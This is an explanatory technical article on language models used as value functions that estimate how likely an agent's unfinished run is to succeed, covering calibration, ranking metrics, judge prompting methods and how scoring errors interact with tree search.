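# Language models as value functions for agents: how reliably they score partial runs, and whether debate helps

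## Agents, partial runs and what a value function estimates

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes a task or runs out of steps. Such agents repair software, operate desktop programs and shop. Many of their attempts fail, often after using a lot of time and money, so it helps to estimate early whether an attempt is going well. A value function takes a task and an unfinished attempt and returns the probability that the attempt will succeed. Since 2023 researchers have often used a language model as the value function, prompting it to read the attempt so far and give a score. The score can guide a search over alternative actions, trigger a fresh start, or end an attempt that looks hopeless. Experiments can test how accurate these scores are and whether they improve when several models debate them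 first, but neither question has a clear answer until researchers settle what the score should estimate.

### A shopping agent, five clicks in

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy an electric kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres, costs under $40 and arrives by Friday. The agent may take up to thirty actions in a browser. It opens the kitchen category, clicks a price filter, opens a product page, picks a colour and clicks "Add to cart". With twenty-five actions left, will it succeed?

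The base rate of success on such errands is not high. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the payments company Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. The agents bought or suggested something suitable on only 57% of the trips.

In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build simulated web shops for testing agents. They define a task as a shop, a starting state, an instruction in ordinary language, and a check that marks the agent's whole attempt as a success or failure. An action is one thing the agent does to the environment. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve kinds of action for web agents, including clicking, typing, scrolling, going back a page, and stopping with an answer. An observation is what the agent receives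 in return, usually a screenshot of the page or a text version of it.

Unlike the observation, the state is the full condition of the environment, including everything that no page displays. For example, the shop's database holds a stock count for the kettle, which the agent may learn only at checkout. Koh and colleagues compute scores from the instruction and the observations alone, and cite private database entries as the reason. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, do the same.

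The information on the screen limits how accurate any score can be. Suppose the kettle is out of stock in half of the cases that look exactly like this one. The agent succeeds 80% of the time when the kettle is in stock and 20% of the time when it has to find another. The screenshot doesn't show whether the kettle is in stock, so the best possible estimate from it is 0.5, although the true chance of success is either 0.8 or 0.2.

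A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last; many papers call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". A partial run is everything the agent has done and seen up to some step of an unfinished run, which papers also call a "prefix" or "history". The kettle agent's partial run consists of the instruction, five clicks and the pages that followed them. A judge is a language model that scores a run, a step or a debate. Self-evaluation is judging by the same model that produced the run, even in a fresh context with a different prompt. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where the judge may have different instructions and information from the agent but shares its base model.

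### The value of a partial run

The value of a partial run is the probability that this agent, continuing from this point with its remaining budget, will succeed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, give the definition in a form that fits the rest of the literature well:

V(h_t) = Pr[success | h_t, this agent, remaining budget B − t]

Here h_t is the partial run after t steps and B is the number of steps allowed for the whole run. The probability comes from the agent's randomness, because a language model samples its outputs and an agent that resumes twice from the same point may act differently. If the kettle agent would complete the purchase properly in 70 of 100 runs resumed from its fifth click, with 25 actions left, the value is 0.7. Shen and colleagues measure values this way, by restarting real agents. Backgammon players have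 long assessed positions the same way, by playing on many times with fresh dice and counting the wins.

The first and last values can be interpreted directly. V(h_0), the value before the first step, is the agent's pass rate on the task, and V(h_T), the value after the last step, is the outcome, 1 or 0.

The value depends heavily on both the agent and the budget named in the definition. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave seven models the same 662 shopping tasks and the same tools. The shopper's query stated some requirements, while others were in a profile or were revealed only if the agent asked. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 57.1% of the tasks and the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 19.5%. Those percentages are starting values averaged over tasks, and the threefold difference between them comes entirely from the model used as the agent. A score that reflects what a better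 agent would do from a given point is too high for the agent that has to continue the run. Similarly, a backgammon program that plays a certain type of position badly will undervalue that type when it plays games out to assess it.

Du and colleagues set a budget of 100 tool calls per run. When they cut the recorded runs off at 50, Opus 4.6 lost 3.6 percentage points and Kimi K2.6 lost 4.0. Half of the Opus runs needed no more than 16 calls, so its whole loss fell on a minority of long runs. A run that has made 49 calls and is still comparing products may have a fair chance of success under the 100-call limit and almost none under the 50-call limit, though its transcript so far is the same in both cases. There is therefore no single right estimate of the run's chances for a judge that sees only the transcript and is told nothing about the agent or the number of steps left.

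### Progress, good steps and final outcomes

Value is different from progress, which is how much of the task is already done. Progress is the most common substitute for value because it is easier to see on the screen. If the kettle task has ten requirements and the agent has met nine, but the tenth is delivery to an island that the shop does not serve, progress is 90% and value is zero. An agent that has just opened the home page has made no progress, but on an easy task its value may be 0.95.

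End-of-run results also show that choosing the agent that meets more requirements can mean choosing the one that completes fewer tasks. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, GPT-5.4 satisfied 81.0% of the individual requirements but completed only 47.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.6 satisfied 76.6% of the requirements and completed 57.1% of the tasks. This is probably partly because Opus left about 15% of its runs unfinished, which would lower its share of requirements met.

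Another substitute is the correctness of the latest step. A judge can mark a line in a mathematical proof as false, but Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that actions on the web are rarely right or wrong in this way. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back and lose only a step or two. An agent that has to post a comment may first need to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal. A judge that marks steps one by one will tend to penalize both actions.

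The standard tool for relating steps to value comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and reward. Xi and colleagues write Q(s, a) for the probability of success after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) for the average of Q over the actions the agent might take there. The advantage of an action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the kettle agent stands at 0.70 and clicks on an advertisement for descaling powder, its chance may fall to 0.68, an advantage of −0.02. The click was plainly wrong and hardly matters. With two actions left in the budget, the same click could cost nearly everything. Nor can the agent take back every mistake: Koh and colleagues note that placing an order is typically difficult to undo, so a purchase of the wrong kettle can bring the value to zero in one step. (Readers of *AgentPRM* should know that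 its "progress" means this change in value between steps. Here progress always means the share of the task already done.)

The value of a partial run is its probability of success. A run with a value of 0.7 fails three times in ten, and the estimate of 0.7 is still correct when it does. A single result can refute a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. Assessing a scorer therefore requires either many continuations from the same point or many runs, each with a score and an outcome. Most studies use many runs, and the measures they report need to be interpreted carefully.

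### Ranking and calibration

Six partial runs are enough to show how scoring can go right or wrong. Three are on the kettle task, and three are on a harder task, finding headphones. Two imaginary scorers rate each partial run, and then the runs continue until they end.

| Run | Task | Outcome | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle | Success | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Kettle | Success | 0.95 | 0.67 |
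| 3 | Kettle | Failure | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Headphones | Success | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Headphones | Failure | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 6 | Headphones | Failure | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Discrimination is the ability to score successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains nine such pairs. Scorer A ranks all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. Scorer B ranks four correctly, ties on four and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of six out of nine, or 0.67.

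Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the runs scored at 70% should succeed. Scorer A is very poorly calibrated, since its average score is 0.91 but only half of the runs succeed. Scorer B is perfectly calibrated because two of the three runs it scores at 0.67 succeed, as does one of the three it scores at 0.33.

Kaddour and colleagues use three common measures of calibration. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the success rate, and Scorer A's overconfidence is 0.41. Expected calibration error groups similar estimates together, compares each group's average with its success rate, and averages the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better, and it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Scorer A's Brier score is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 it would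 get by always estimating 0.5.

Calibration and ranking can change independently. Subtracting 0.4 from all of Scorer A's numbers greatly improves its calibration but leaves the order of the runs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar effect when they told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before estimating whether a software patch was correct. Its estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches (0.11) as for bad ones (0.12). Calibration error dropped from 0.42 to 0.30, but AUROC did not improve.

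Scorer B has an AUROC of 0.67 even though it gives every run of a task the same score. Its scores distinguish the harder task from the easier one, but not the failing runs of a task from the successful ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two real tasks from the web framework Django. An agent solved one task in nine attempts out of ten and the other in one out of ten. A predictor that uses only those two rates, and never looks at a run, reaches an AUROC of 0.900 over the twenty runs together but exactly 0.500 within either task. Within-task AUROC corrects for this by comparing successes and failures only between runs of the same task by the same agent. By that measure Scorer A still has 1.0 and Scorer B has 0.5.

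Which property matters depends on how the scores are used. An agent that tries two different clicks from the same page must decide which branch to pursue. The two partial runs are siblings, with the same task, agent and history up to the last action. Only the order of their scores matters, so Scorer A is ideal despite its inflated scores, and Scorer B is useless. A rule that abandons any run with a score below 0.5 would never fire under Scorer A, while under Scorer B it would abandon all three headphone runs, including the one that would have succeeded. A threshold on a probability needs both discrimination within the task and scores that match actual success rates.

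The second demand is especially clear when an agent must decide whether to restart. Shen and colleagues say it should restart when a new run with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than the current one. If a fresh attempt within twenty-five actions would succeed half the time, the kettle agent should restart at a value of 0.3 and carry on at 0.7. A scorer that gives every run 0.9 will never recommend restarting. Operators with a record of past scores and outcomes can correct inflated scores, for instance by learning that Scorer A's real dividing line is 0.92. They can't correct a scorer that fails to tell good runs from bad, because its scores don't contain the information they would need. Knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding where to allocate computation, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues stress, but not in deciding whether to stop the current run.

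### From game programs to prompted judges

Value functions are much older than language models. Chess programs such as Deep Blue judged positions by rules their programmers had written. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a neural network to evaluate backgammon positions through self-play. By 1993, after 1.5 million games, it played just below the level of the best humans. In Go, Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling what follows from it, and the method later became a core part of AlphaGo (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*).

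In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model to reason about the position, as a third option beside programmed and learned evaluation. Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed intermediate equations and rated each partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and a search kept the five best at every step. This method solved 74% of 100 puzzles, against 4% when GPT-4 reasoned its way to an answer in one pass. Yao and colleagues remarked that the ratings need only be roughly helpful, which is reasonable when they mainly serve to pick the best five. The game also makes partial solutions easier to evaluate, because a puzzle lasts only three steps and the numbers still in play are the entire state.

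In 2024 researchers applied the method to environments that an agent can only partly observe. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o score screenshots from working copies of shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. Using those scores to guide search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on the VisualWebArena benchmark from 18.9% to 26.4%. Later that year Yu and colleagues replaced the single judge with a debate, in which one model argues that the current state is promising, another argues that it is not, and a third reads both arguments and gives the score.

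## How a language model is made to score a partial run

A prompted value function consists of a prompt that shows a language model the partial run, a question about the run, and a rule that turns the reply into a number. It requires no training. In several widely used versions, the model is asked to judge something other than the probability of success.

### What the judge reads

Koh and colleagues print the full prompt of their web judge. For the kettle agent, it would contain the shopper's instruction, screenshots of the most recent pages, a list of recent actions, the agent's latest response and the address of the current page. These follow a longer set of instructions that defines success for three types of task. If the user wants information, the agent must have stopped and given the answer. If the user wants to reach a page, the browser must be on that page. If the user wants something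 changed, the agent must have committed the change, so a review typed but not posted counts as a failure.

The prompt doesn't include which model the agent is or how many actions it has left, although the value depends on both. Older pages also drop out of the prompt. This made little difference in Koh and colleagues' experiments, where agents stopped after five actions. In a run of fifty steps, though, a delivery restriction shown on the third page would have dropped out long before the judge scored the checkout.

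A language model can score runs badly if the prompt leaves out important facts. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Hao Yu (2026) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft using only a language model's rankings of short text descriptions of its attempts. The first descriptions omitted the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, and every attempt in all five training runs ended in a crash. After Yu added both, the program landed in 27% of attempts by the end of training, crashed in 30%, and ran out of time in the rest.

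### Verdicts, sampled and averaged

Koh and colleagues ask the judge to write down its thoughts, then a status of "success" or "failure", and then whether the agent is on the right track. A success is worth 1, a failure on the right track is worth 0.5, and any other failure is worth 0, as is an invalid reply. GPT-4o answers the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1.0, a setting that leaves the model's natural randomness in place, and the score is the average. If 4 of the replies about the kettle run are "success", 10 are "on track" and 6 are "off track", the score is:

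(4 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 20 = 0.45

A single reply can only give 0, 0.5 or 1, while the average of 20 can take 41 values. With this mix of replies, the average also varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.08 compared with 0.35 for a single reply. In a 2024 test on 200 web tasks, Koh and colleagues' search agent succeeded on 28.5% of tasks with one reply per state, 32.5% with five and 37.0% with 20. The extra replies were affordable because, by Koh and colleagues' estimate, scoring a state cost about half as much as choosing an action, which needs a longer prompt.

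The average hides how much the replies agree. Eighteen "on track" replies and two "off track" replies also give 0.45, even though those replies are almost unanimous.

The scale is a bigger problem. When the kettle agent has the right kettle in its cart and needs one more click to order it, its value may be 0.95. But it hasn't placed the order, so the correct reply is "failure, on the right track", which is worth 0.5. An incomplete purchase can score above 0.5 only if the model sometimes wrongly replies "success", as it did four times in the example above. Koh and colleagues describe the score as the likelihood that the current state is a goal state, and the scale suits that better than forecasting. It can still rank siblings, since a more promising page should get more "on track" replies.

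The single judge that Yu and colleagues use as a baseline works in nearly the same way. It answers a multiple-choice question 20 times at temperature 1.0, and its score is the average of those answers once they are converted to numbers. The paper doesn't list the numbers, but it gives some of the options for the judge in its debate version: the agent has stopped with the correct answer, it is very close to finishing, or it still needs a few more actions. These options are finer than Koh and colleagues' three levels, but they measure progress rather than value because they describe how much work remains.

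Averaging removes only the errors that vary from one reply to the next. Let b be the gap between the judge's long-run average and the true value, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single reply. The expected squared error of an average of K replies is then:

b² + σ²/K

Perhaps the shop usually misses Friday delivery, so the kettle run's value is only 0.2, but the judge lacks this information and its replies average 0.45. The bias b is then 0.25. If the replies have a standard deviation σ of 0.35, averaging twenty of them instead of using one cuts the expected squared error from 0.185 to 0.069. Averaging more replies can't bring the error below 0.0625, the square of the bias.

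### A stated probability

A more direct approach is to ask the model for the probability of success: "The agent has 25 actions left. What is the probability that it will complete the purchase?" This question matches the definition of value, and the model can answer it in one call with a few words of output.

Many prompts that request a number ask for a rating rather than a probability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge considers a response's helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and returns a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Such a rating would have to be calibrated against past outcomes before it could be used as a probability.

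Stated numbers also bunch together. Hao Yu asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to score 2,046 descriptions of landing attempts from 0 to 10. The model gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0. These two scores covered about half of the descriptions, and as a result half of the pairs Yu wanted to compare were tied. Asking several times and averaging would break some of these ties, but it wouldn't correct a general tendency to answer 9.

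Asking the model narrower questions may improve its scores. In *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model splits a research question into separate requirements, looks for evidence on each one, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found. The score is the share of requirements that are supported. In tests, GPT-5-mini was given four candidate answers per question. When at least one was right, the model picked a right one 90.7% of the time with this method, compared with 88.5% when it chose the answer with the highest stated confidence and 87.1% when it gave each answer an overall verification score.

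The rule that turns verdicts into numbers had a larger effect than these differences. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard web research questions, counting "not found" verdicts as supported cut GPT-5-mini's final accuracy from 60.5% to 50.5%. Those tests used finished answers. In a partial run, most requirements are still unresolved, so the share of requirements supported by evidence would mainly measure how far the run has gotten.

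### The probability of an answer token

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities can turn one reply into a graded score. The simplest version asks whether a statement such as "the task is complete" is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a scale of 20 grades and compute the average grade, weighted by probability:

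score = Σ p(g) × φ(g)

Here p(g) is the probability that the model writes grade g, and φ(g) is the number that the grade stands for. The grades are letters so that each is a single token.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains with a derivation why the weighted average retains more information than the most likely grade. For example, a judge might assign 60% probability to grade 4 and 40% to grade 5 for one run, and 60% to grade 4 and 40% to grade 3 for its sibling. The most likely grade is 4 in both cases, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

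Kwok and colleagues illustrate the effect with two attempts at speeding up a database query. One agent checked its new query against the original database and succeeded. The other tested its query only on a database that it had built itself, and failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times under each scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Success ranked higher | Tie | Failure ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
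| Most likely grade, 5 grades | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 grades | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 grades | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The weighted average turned many ties into correct rankings and some into wrong ones. If each tie counts as half correct, as in AUROC, accuracy rose from 56% to 69% and then to 77%. That is a real gain, but a smaller one than the rise from 12% to 77%.

The gains were smaller on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Kwok and colleagues measured how often the judge scored a successful run above a failed run of the same task, which is close to within-task AUROC for finished runs. Averaging 16 evaluations raised this figure from 74.7% to 77.5%. Most of the improvement came from the earlier evaluations, and they attribute the smaller gains from later ones to errors that recur across evaluations of the harder cases.

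Varying the question also helped. Kwok and colleagues had the judge score separately whether a run met the specification, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each score alone was right for 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs, and their average was right for 78.3%. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined the grade probabilities of several models, using weights that change from case to case, and did better than the strongest single model in 12 of 16 tests. A judge's mistakes depend partly on the question and the model, so combining different questions or models can reduce errors that remain when one question is repeated. Liu and colleagues also found that the best range of grades varied with the judge and the dataset.

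Reasoning before scoring can make token probabilities less useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges used the weighted average, skipping written reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. This is probably because the written reasoning usually reaches a verdict before the grade appears, so nearly all of the probability falls on one grade. The probabilities then reflect a single line of reasoning, whereas Koh and colleagues' 20 replies each contain a separate one. The finding may not hold for agents, since judging a long run may require more reasoning than judging a short written answer. Kwok and colleagues do tell their judge to analyse the runs before grading them.

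Reading token probabilities takes only one call, so it is cheaper than sampling 20 replies. But some leading providers don't make the probabilities available. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for these providers' models.

Most of these results concern finished runs. Kwok and colleagues also scored partial runs from Terminal-Bench and measured the rank correlation between step number and score, where 1 means the score rises at every step. The correlation was 0.848 in successful runs and 0.769 in failed ones. A true value function's estimates would have to fall, on average, during failed runs, because they must end at 0. Scores that rise almost as steadily in failed runs as in successful ones measure progress, which is how Kwok and colleagues present them. However, rank correlation ignores the size of each rise, so scores in the failed runs may have risen much less. In the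 one pair of runs that Kwok and colleagues plot, the failed run's scores stay well below the successful run's.

The probability of "True" has a different weakness. On videos of robots at work, Kwok and colleagues found that this type of scorer tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately and stay there, even in attempts that later failed. The scorer can't rank partial runs that all score 1.0.

### Scoring siblings together

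The methods described so far can all score a partial run on its own. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, February 2026) jointly scores the partial runs that branch from the same state. The system searches over actions on a desktop computer. From a given state, the agent proposes up to five actions, drops near-duplicates such as two clicks on the same button, and tries the rest. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action and lists what changed. The judge then receives the task, the starting screenshot, and each run's list of changes and final screenshot. It scores each run from −1 (harmful or completely wrong) to 1 (complete or nearly so).

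Under the prompt, the judge must rely only on what the screenshots show, whatever the agent claims to have done, and must give two siblings different scores unless they are indistinguishable.

Tang and colleagues give two main reasons for comparing siblings rather than scoring each one separately. First, language models use numerical scales inconsistently when they score one item at a time, and small changes in the prompt can shift the result. Second, separate scores are prone to anchoring, in which an initial impression biases the score. Both problems matter most when siblings differ by a single click, because the difference in their values may be smaller than the variation in the scores. Judging siblings together gives them a common point of reference.

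With GPT-5-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the full system succeeded on 64.27% of tasks. When Tang and colleagues replaced the joint judge with one that scored each sibling independently, success fell to 57.96%, a difference of about 23 tasks out of roughly 360. This supports joint scoring, but it is a single result for a complete system and doesn't directly measure how often either judge ranked the siblings correctly.

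Hao Yu measured the rankings themselves, on landing attempts that shared a starting point. Two Gemini models judged descriptions of what happened from a given moment onward, and Yu checked their preferences against the simulator's own reward. Ties again count as half:

| Judge | Separate scores, 0 to 10 | Ranking the whole group | Comparing two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
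| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

For both models, comparing two runs was more accurate than scoring each separately, and the stronger model gained more from comparison. Much of the gap comes from ties, where separate scoring gave both runs the same score. On pairs that received different scores, separate scoring was right roughly 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, although those pairs may have been easier than average. Finer scores, such as weighted averages of token probabilities, might therefore close part of the gap.

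The low figures are partly due to a rule that the task description didn't mention. The simulator gave no landing bonus to craft that stood safely on the ground with their engines still firing slightly. The rankings were essentially perfect when only one of the two craft had crashed, but every method was close to chance when the outcomes were nearly equal. The test also differs from forecasting, because the judges read how each attempt turned out, which a judge of a partial run has to predict.

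Joint scoring takes fewer model calls, since one reply can cover five siblings, while sampling 20 replies for each sibling would take 100. The prompt gets longer with every sibling, and in Agent Alpha each one also needs its own list of changes. A single joint reply doesn't average out random noise, but it keeps an error common to all the siblings, such as general leniency, from affecting their order. A mistake about one sibling, such as a misread price, still affects the order.

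Comparison also introduces a new error, since judges may favour whichever run they read first or second. In *ArenaRL* (2026), the judge scores each pair of runs twice, with the order reversed the second time. Kwok and colleagues also show the judge two runs at once, and they begin with a round in which every run appears once in each position. Five siblings shown together can appear in 120 orders, so a judge can try only a sample of them.

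The main limitation of joint scores is that they are relative. If the shop doesn't deliver to the shopper's island, all five of the kettle agent's next clicks have a value of zero, but a judge told to differentiate will still give them different scores. Agent Alpha also prompts its judge to say which sibling makes the most progress, so even the top score doesn't estimate the chance of success. A click that scores 0.8 may be the best of the five, but the score doesn't show whether it is worth making or whether a branch elsewhere in the search is better.

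## How search uses the scores, and what their errors do

A tree search tries several actions from a state, scores the resulting states and continues from the most promising one. This helps the agent when good states score higher than bad ones. But a search that always follows the highest score also tends to pick states that the judge has overrated, and comparing more states makes it more likely to encounter one.

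### Best-first search

The method of Koh and colleagues keeps a list of states still to be examined, called the frontier. Each round has four steps:

1. The search takes the state with the highest score off the frontier.
2. The judge scores that state. If the score is the best so far, the search records the state as the best one.
3. If the score reaches a preset threshold, or the search has used up its budget of states, the search ends and the agent goes to the best state found.
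4. Otherwise the agent proposes several next actions and tries each of them, and the resulting states join the frontier.

In the main experiments, a search could score up to 20 states, try five actions from each and look up to five actions ahead. Koh and colleagues chose the five actions by sampling 20 replies from the agent and keeping the most common proposals.

New states join the frontier with their parent's score, and the judge scores them only when the search selects them. Scoring them immediately would require switching between branches more often, which is slow on a website. The browser's back button can lose typed text or the scroll position, so the system resets the site and repeats every action on the path to the state.

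Suppose the kettle agent starts its search on a page of results that the judge scores at 0.35. Its five proposed clicks lead to five new states, which all join the frontier at 0.35. The search first visits the page of the cheapest kettle, which holds only 1.2 litres. The judge scores this page at 0.20, so the pages reached from it join the frontier at 0.20. The search then returns to one of the four remaining states, a list sorted by capacity. The judge scores this list at 0.45, so the pages reached from it join the frontier ahead of all the others.

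If the judge overrates a state, the search uses its budget on the pages beneath it, and the agent may end up there. A high enough score also ends the search. If the judge underrates a state, the search explores higher-scored pages first and may use up its budget of 20 before it reaches the pages beneath that state.

Best-first search resembles A*, a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* is guaranteed to find that path if its estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. Wei and colleagues point out that this guarantee can fail when a language model supplies the estimates.

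### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search uses a state's score mainly to rank that state and its immediate children. Monte Carlo tree search also uses it to revise the estimates of all earlier states on the path. Each round follows promising actions from the root of the tree to an unexpanded state. The agent proposes actions there, the judge scores the results, and the search passes the new scores back up the path. In the original method, the score came from playing the game to its end. Systems built on language models often use a judge's score instead, and EXACT uses a score produced through debate.

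The usual rule for choosing an action on the way down is UCT, which stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". From state s, the search takes the action a with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + c × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average of the scores found so far beneath action a, N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search took action a from s. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size.

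For example, the search may have visited the kettle results page 12 times. It took "sort by price" eight times, with an average score of 0.55, and "filter by delivery date" four times, with an average of 0.45. With c at 0.5, the first action gets 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83 and the second gets 0.45 + 0.39 = 0.84. The search therefore tries the delivery filter next, despite its lower average. This gives an underrated action another chance, which best-first search doesn't offer.

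A common variant called PUCT multiplies the bonus by the probability the agent gives to the action. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule and also ends searches early when every open branch scores too low.

### Averaging scores or taking the maximum

Under standard UCT, an action's estimate is the average of the scores beneath it. Some systems use the highest score instead. The choice matters a great deal when one score stands out:

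| Action | Ten scores found beneath it | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by capacity | 0.9 once, 0.3 nine times | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Filter by delivery date | 0.5 ten times | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the 0.9 is accurate, sorting by capacity is the better action, because the agent can take the one good path and ignore the other nine. The maximum reflects this, while the average gives the nine bad paths as much weight as the good one. If the 0.9 is a mistake, using the maximum leads the agent to a path that is worth only 0.3. The average is less affected, since one wrong score in ten raises it by only 0.06.

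*Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes how averaging underestimates a state's true value and taking the maximum overestimates it. As a compromise, it proposes the power mean, which raises the scores to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and the result approaches the maximum as p increases. With a power of 4, "sort by capacity" gets 0.52, just ahead of the delivery filter.

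For desktop tasks, the evidence favours passing the highest score up the search tree rather than the average. Tang and colleagues' system, Agent Alpha, uses the highest score. When they switched it to averaging, its success rate on OSWorld with GPT-5-mini fell from 64.27% to 45.42%. They argue that the agent needs only one successful path, and that averaging dilutes that path's score with those of weaker alternatives. This assumes that the agent can return to the path and repeat it with the same result. If a page sometimes fails to load or an item sells out, one high score is weaker evidence that the path will work again.

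### The selection effect

Taking the maximum overestimates value even when the judge is unbiased, meaning that its scores for any given state would be right on average. Suppose n siblings all have the same true value μ, and the judge's scores vary around it with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is:

μ + σ × m(n)

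Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. If five siblings each have a true value of 0.30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score averages 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.16, or about 0.53. With twenty siblings it averages 0.67. The highest score is too high on average, even though the judge's scores overall are not, because the search selects the sibling with the largest upward error.

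Now suppose that one of the five siblings has a true value of 0.50 and the others remain at 0.30. The better sibling wins if its score exceeds all four of the others. For a gap of Δ between the true values, the probability of this is:

∫ φ(z) × Φ(z + Δ/σ)^(n−1) dz

In this formula, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. With Δ and σ both at 0.2, the search chooses the better sibling about 49% of the time, while picking at random would choose it 20% of the time. The expected true value of its choice is 0.40, compared with 0.34 for a random choice and 0.50 for a perfect one. If the noise falls to 0.1, the chance of choosing the better sibling rises to 79%.

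Selection also affects when a search stops. If a search with a stopping threshold of 0.7 scores 20 states, each with a true value of 0.30 and noise of 0.2, it has a 37% chance of stopping at one of them, even though each fails 70% of the time.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a search over versions of a coding agent in which noisy scores put the wrong version first. One experiment ranked the versions by their success rate on 60 software tasks. The top-ranked version scored 51.7% during the search, but 38.3%, 45.0% and 43.3% in its three other evaluations. A version ranked just below it, at 48.3%, later scored 50.0%, 51.7% and 51.7%. The noise came from the agents' own randomness, since no language model judged the results.

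### Why more search can make results worse

The selection effect makes the winning score misleading, but it doesn't by itself make a wider search harmful. If the share of good candidates stays the same and the noise in each score is independent and drawn from the same normal distribution, adding candidates makes the winner more likely to be good. A wider search gives worse results only if there is another problem, such as scoring errors that favour bad states.

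Suppose one in ten of the kettle agent's proposed clicks leads to a bundle offer. The page shows the right kettle at the right price, so the judge scores it at 0.9, but the shop can't deliver the bundle by Friday, so the page's true value is zero. The other clicks lead to states with a true value of 0.4, which the judge scores correctly.

| Clicks compared | Chance that a bundle offer is among them | Expected value of the chosen state |
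|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.05 |

An agent without search would usually miss the trap, but a wide search almost always finds it, and the judge then scores it above every other option. Averaging many of the judge's replies wouldn't remove this bias.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied this problem in beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on exam-style questions. They scored partial answers either by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, or with a separate model trained to judge whether reasoning steps are correct. When the search widened from one partial answer to four, accuracy with perplexity scores dropped by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely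 changed for Qwen. With the trained judge, accuracy rose by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of candidates worth comparing. In their model one candidate is right and n − 1 are wrong, and the best wrong score is inflated by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to the quality gap Δ gives:

maximum useful number of candidates = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

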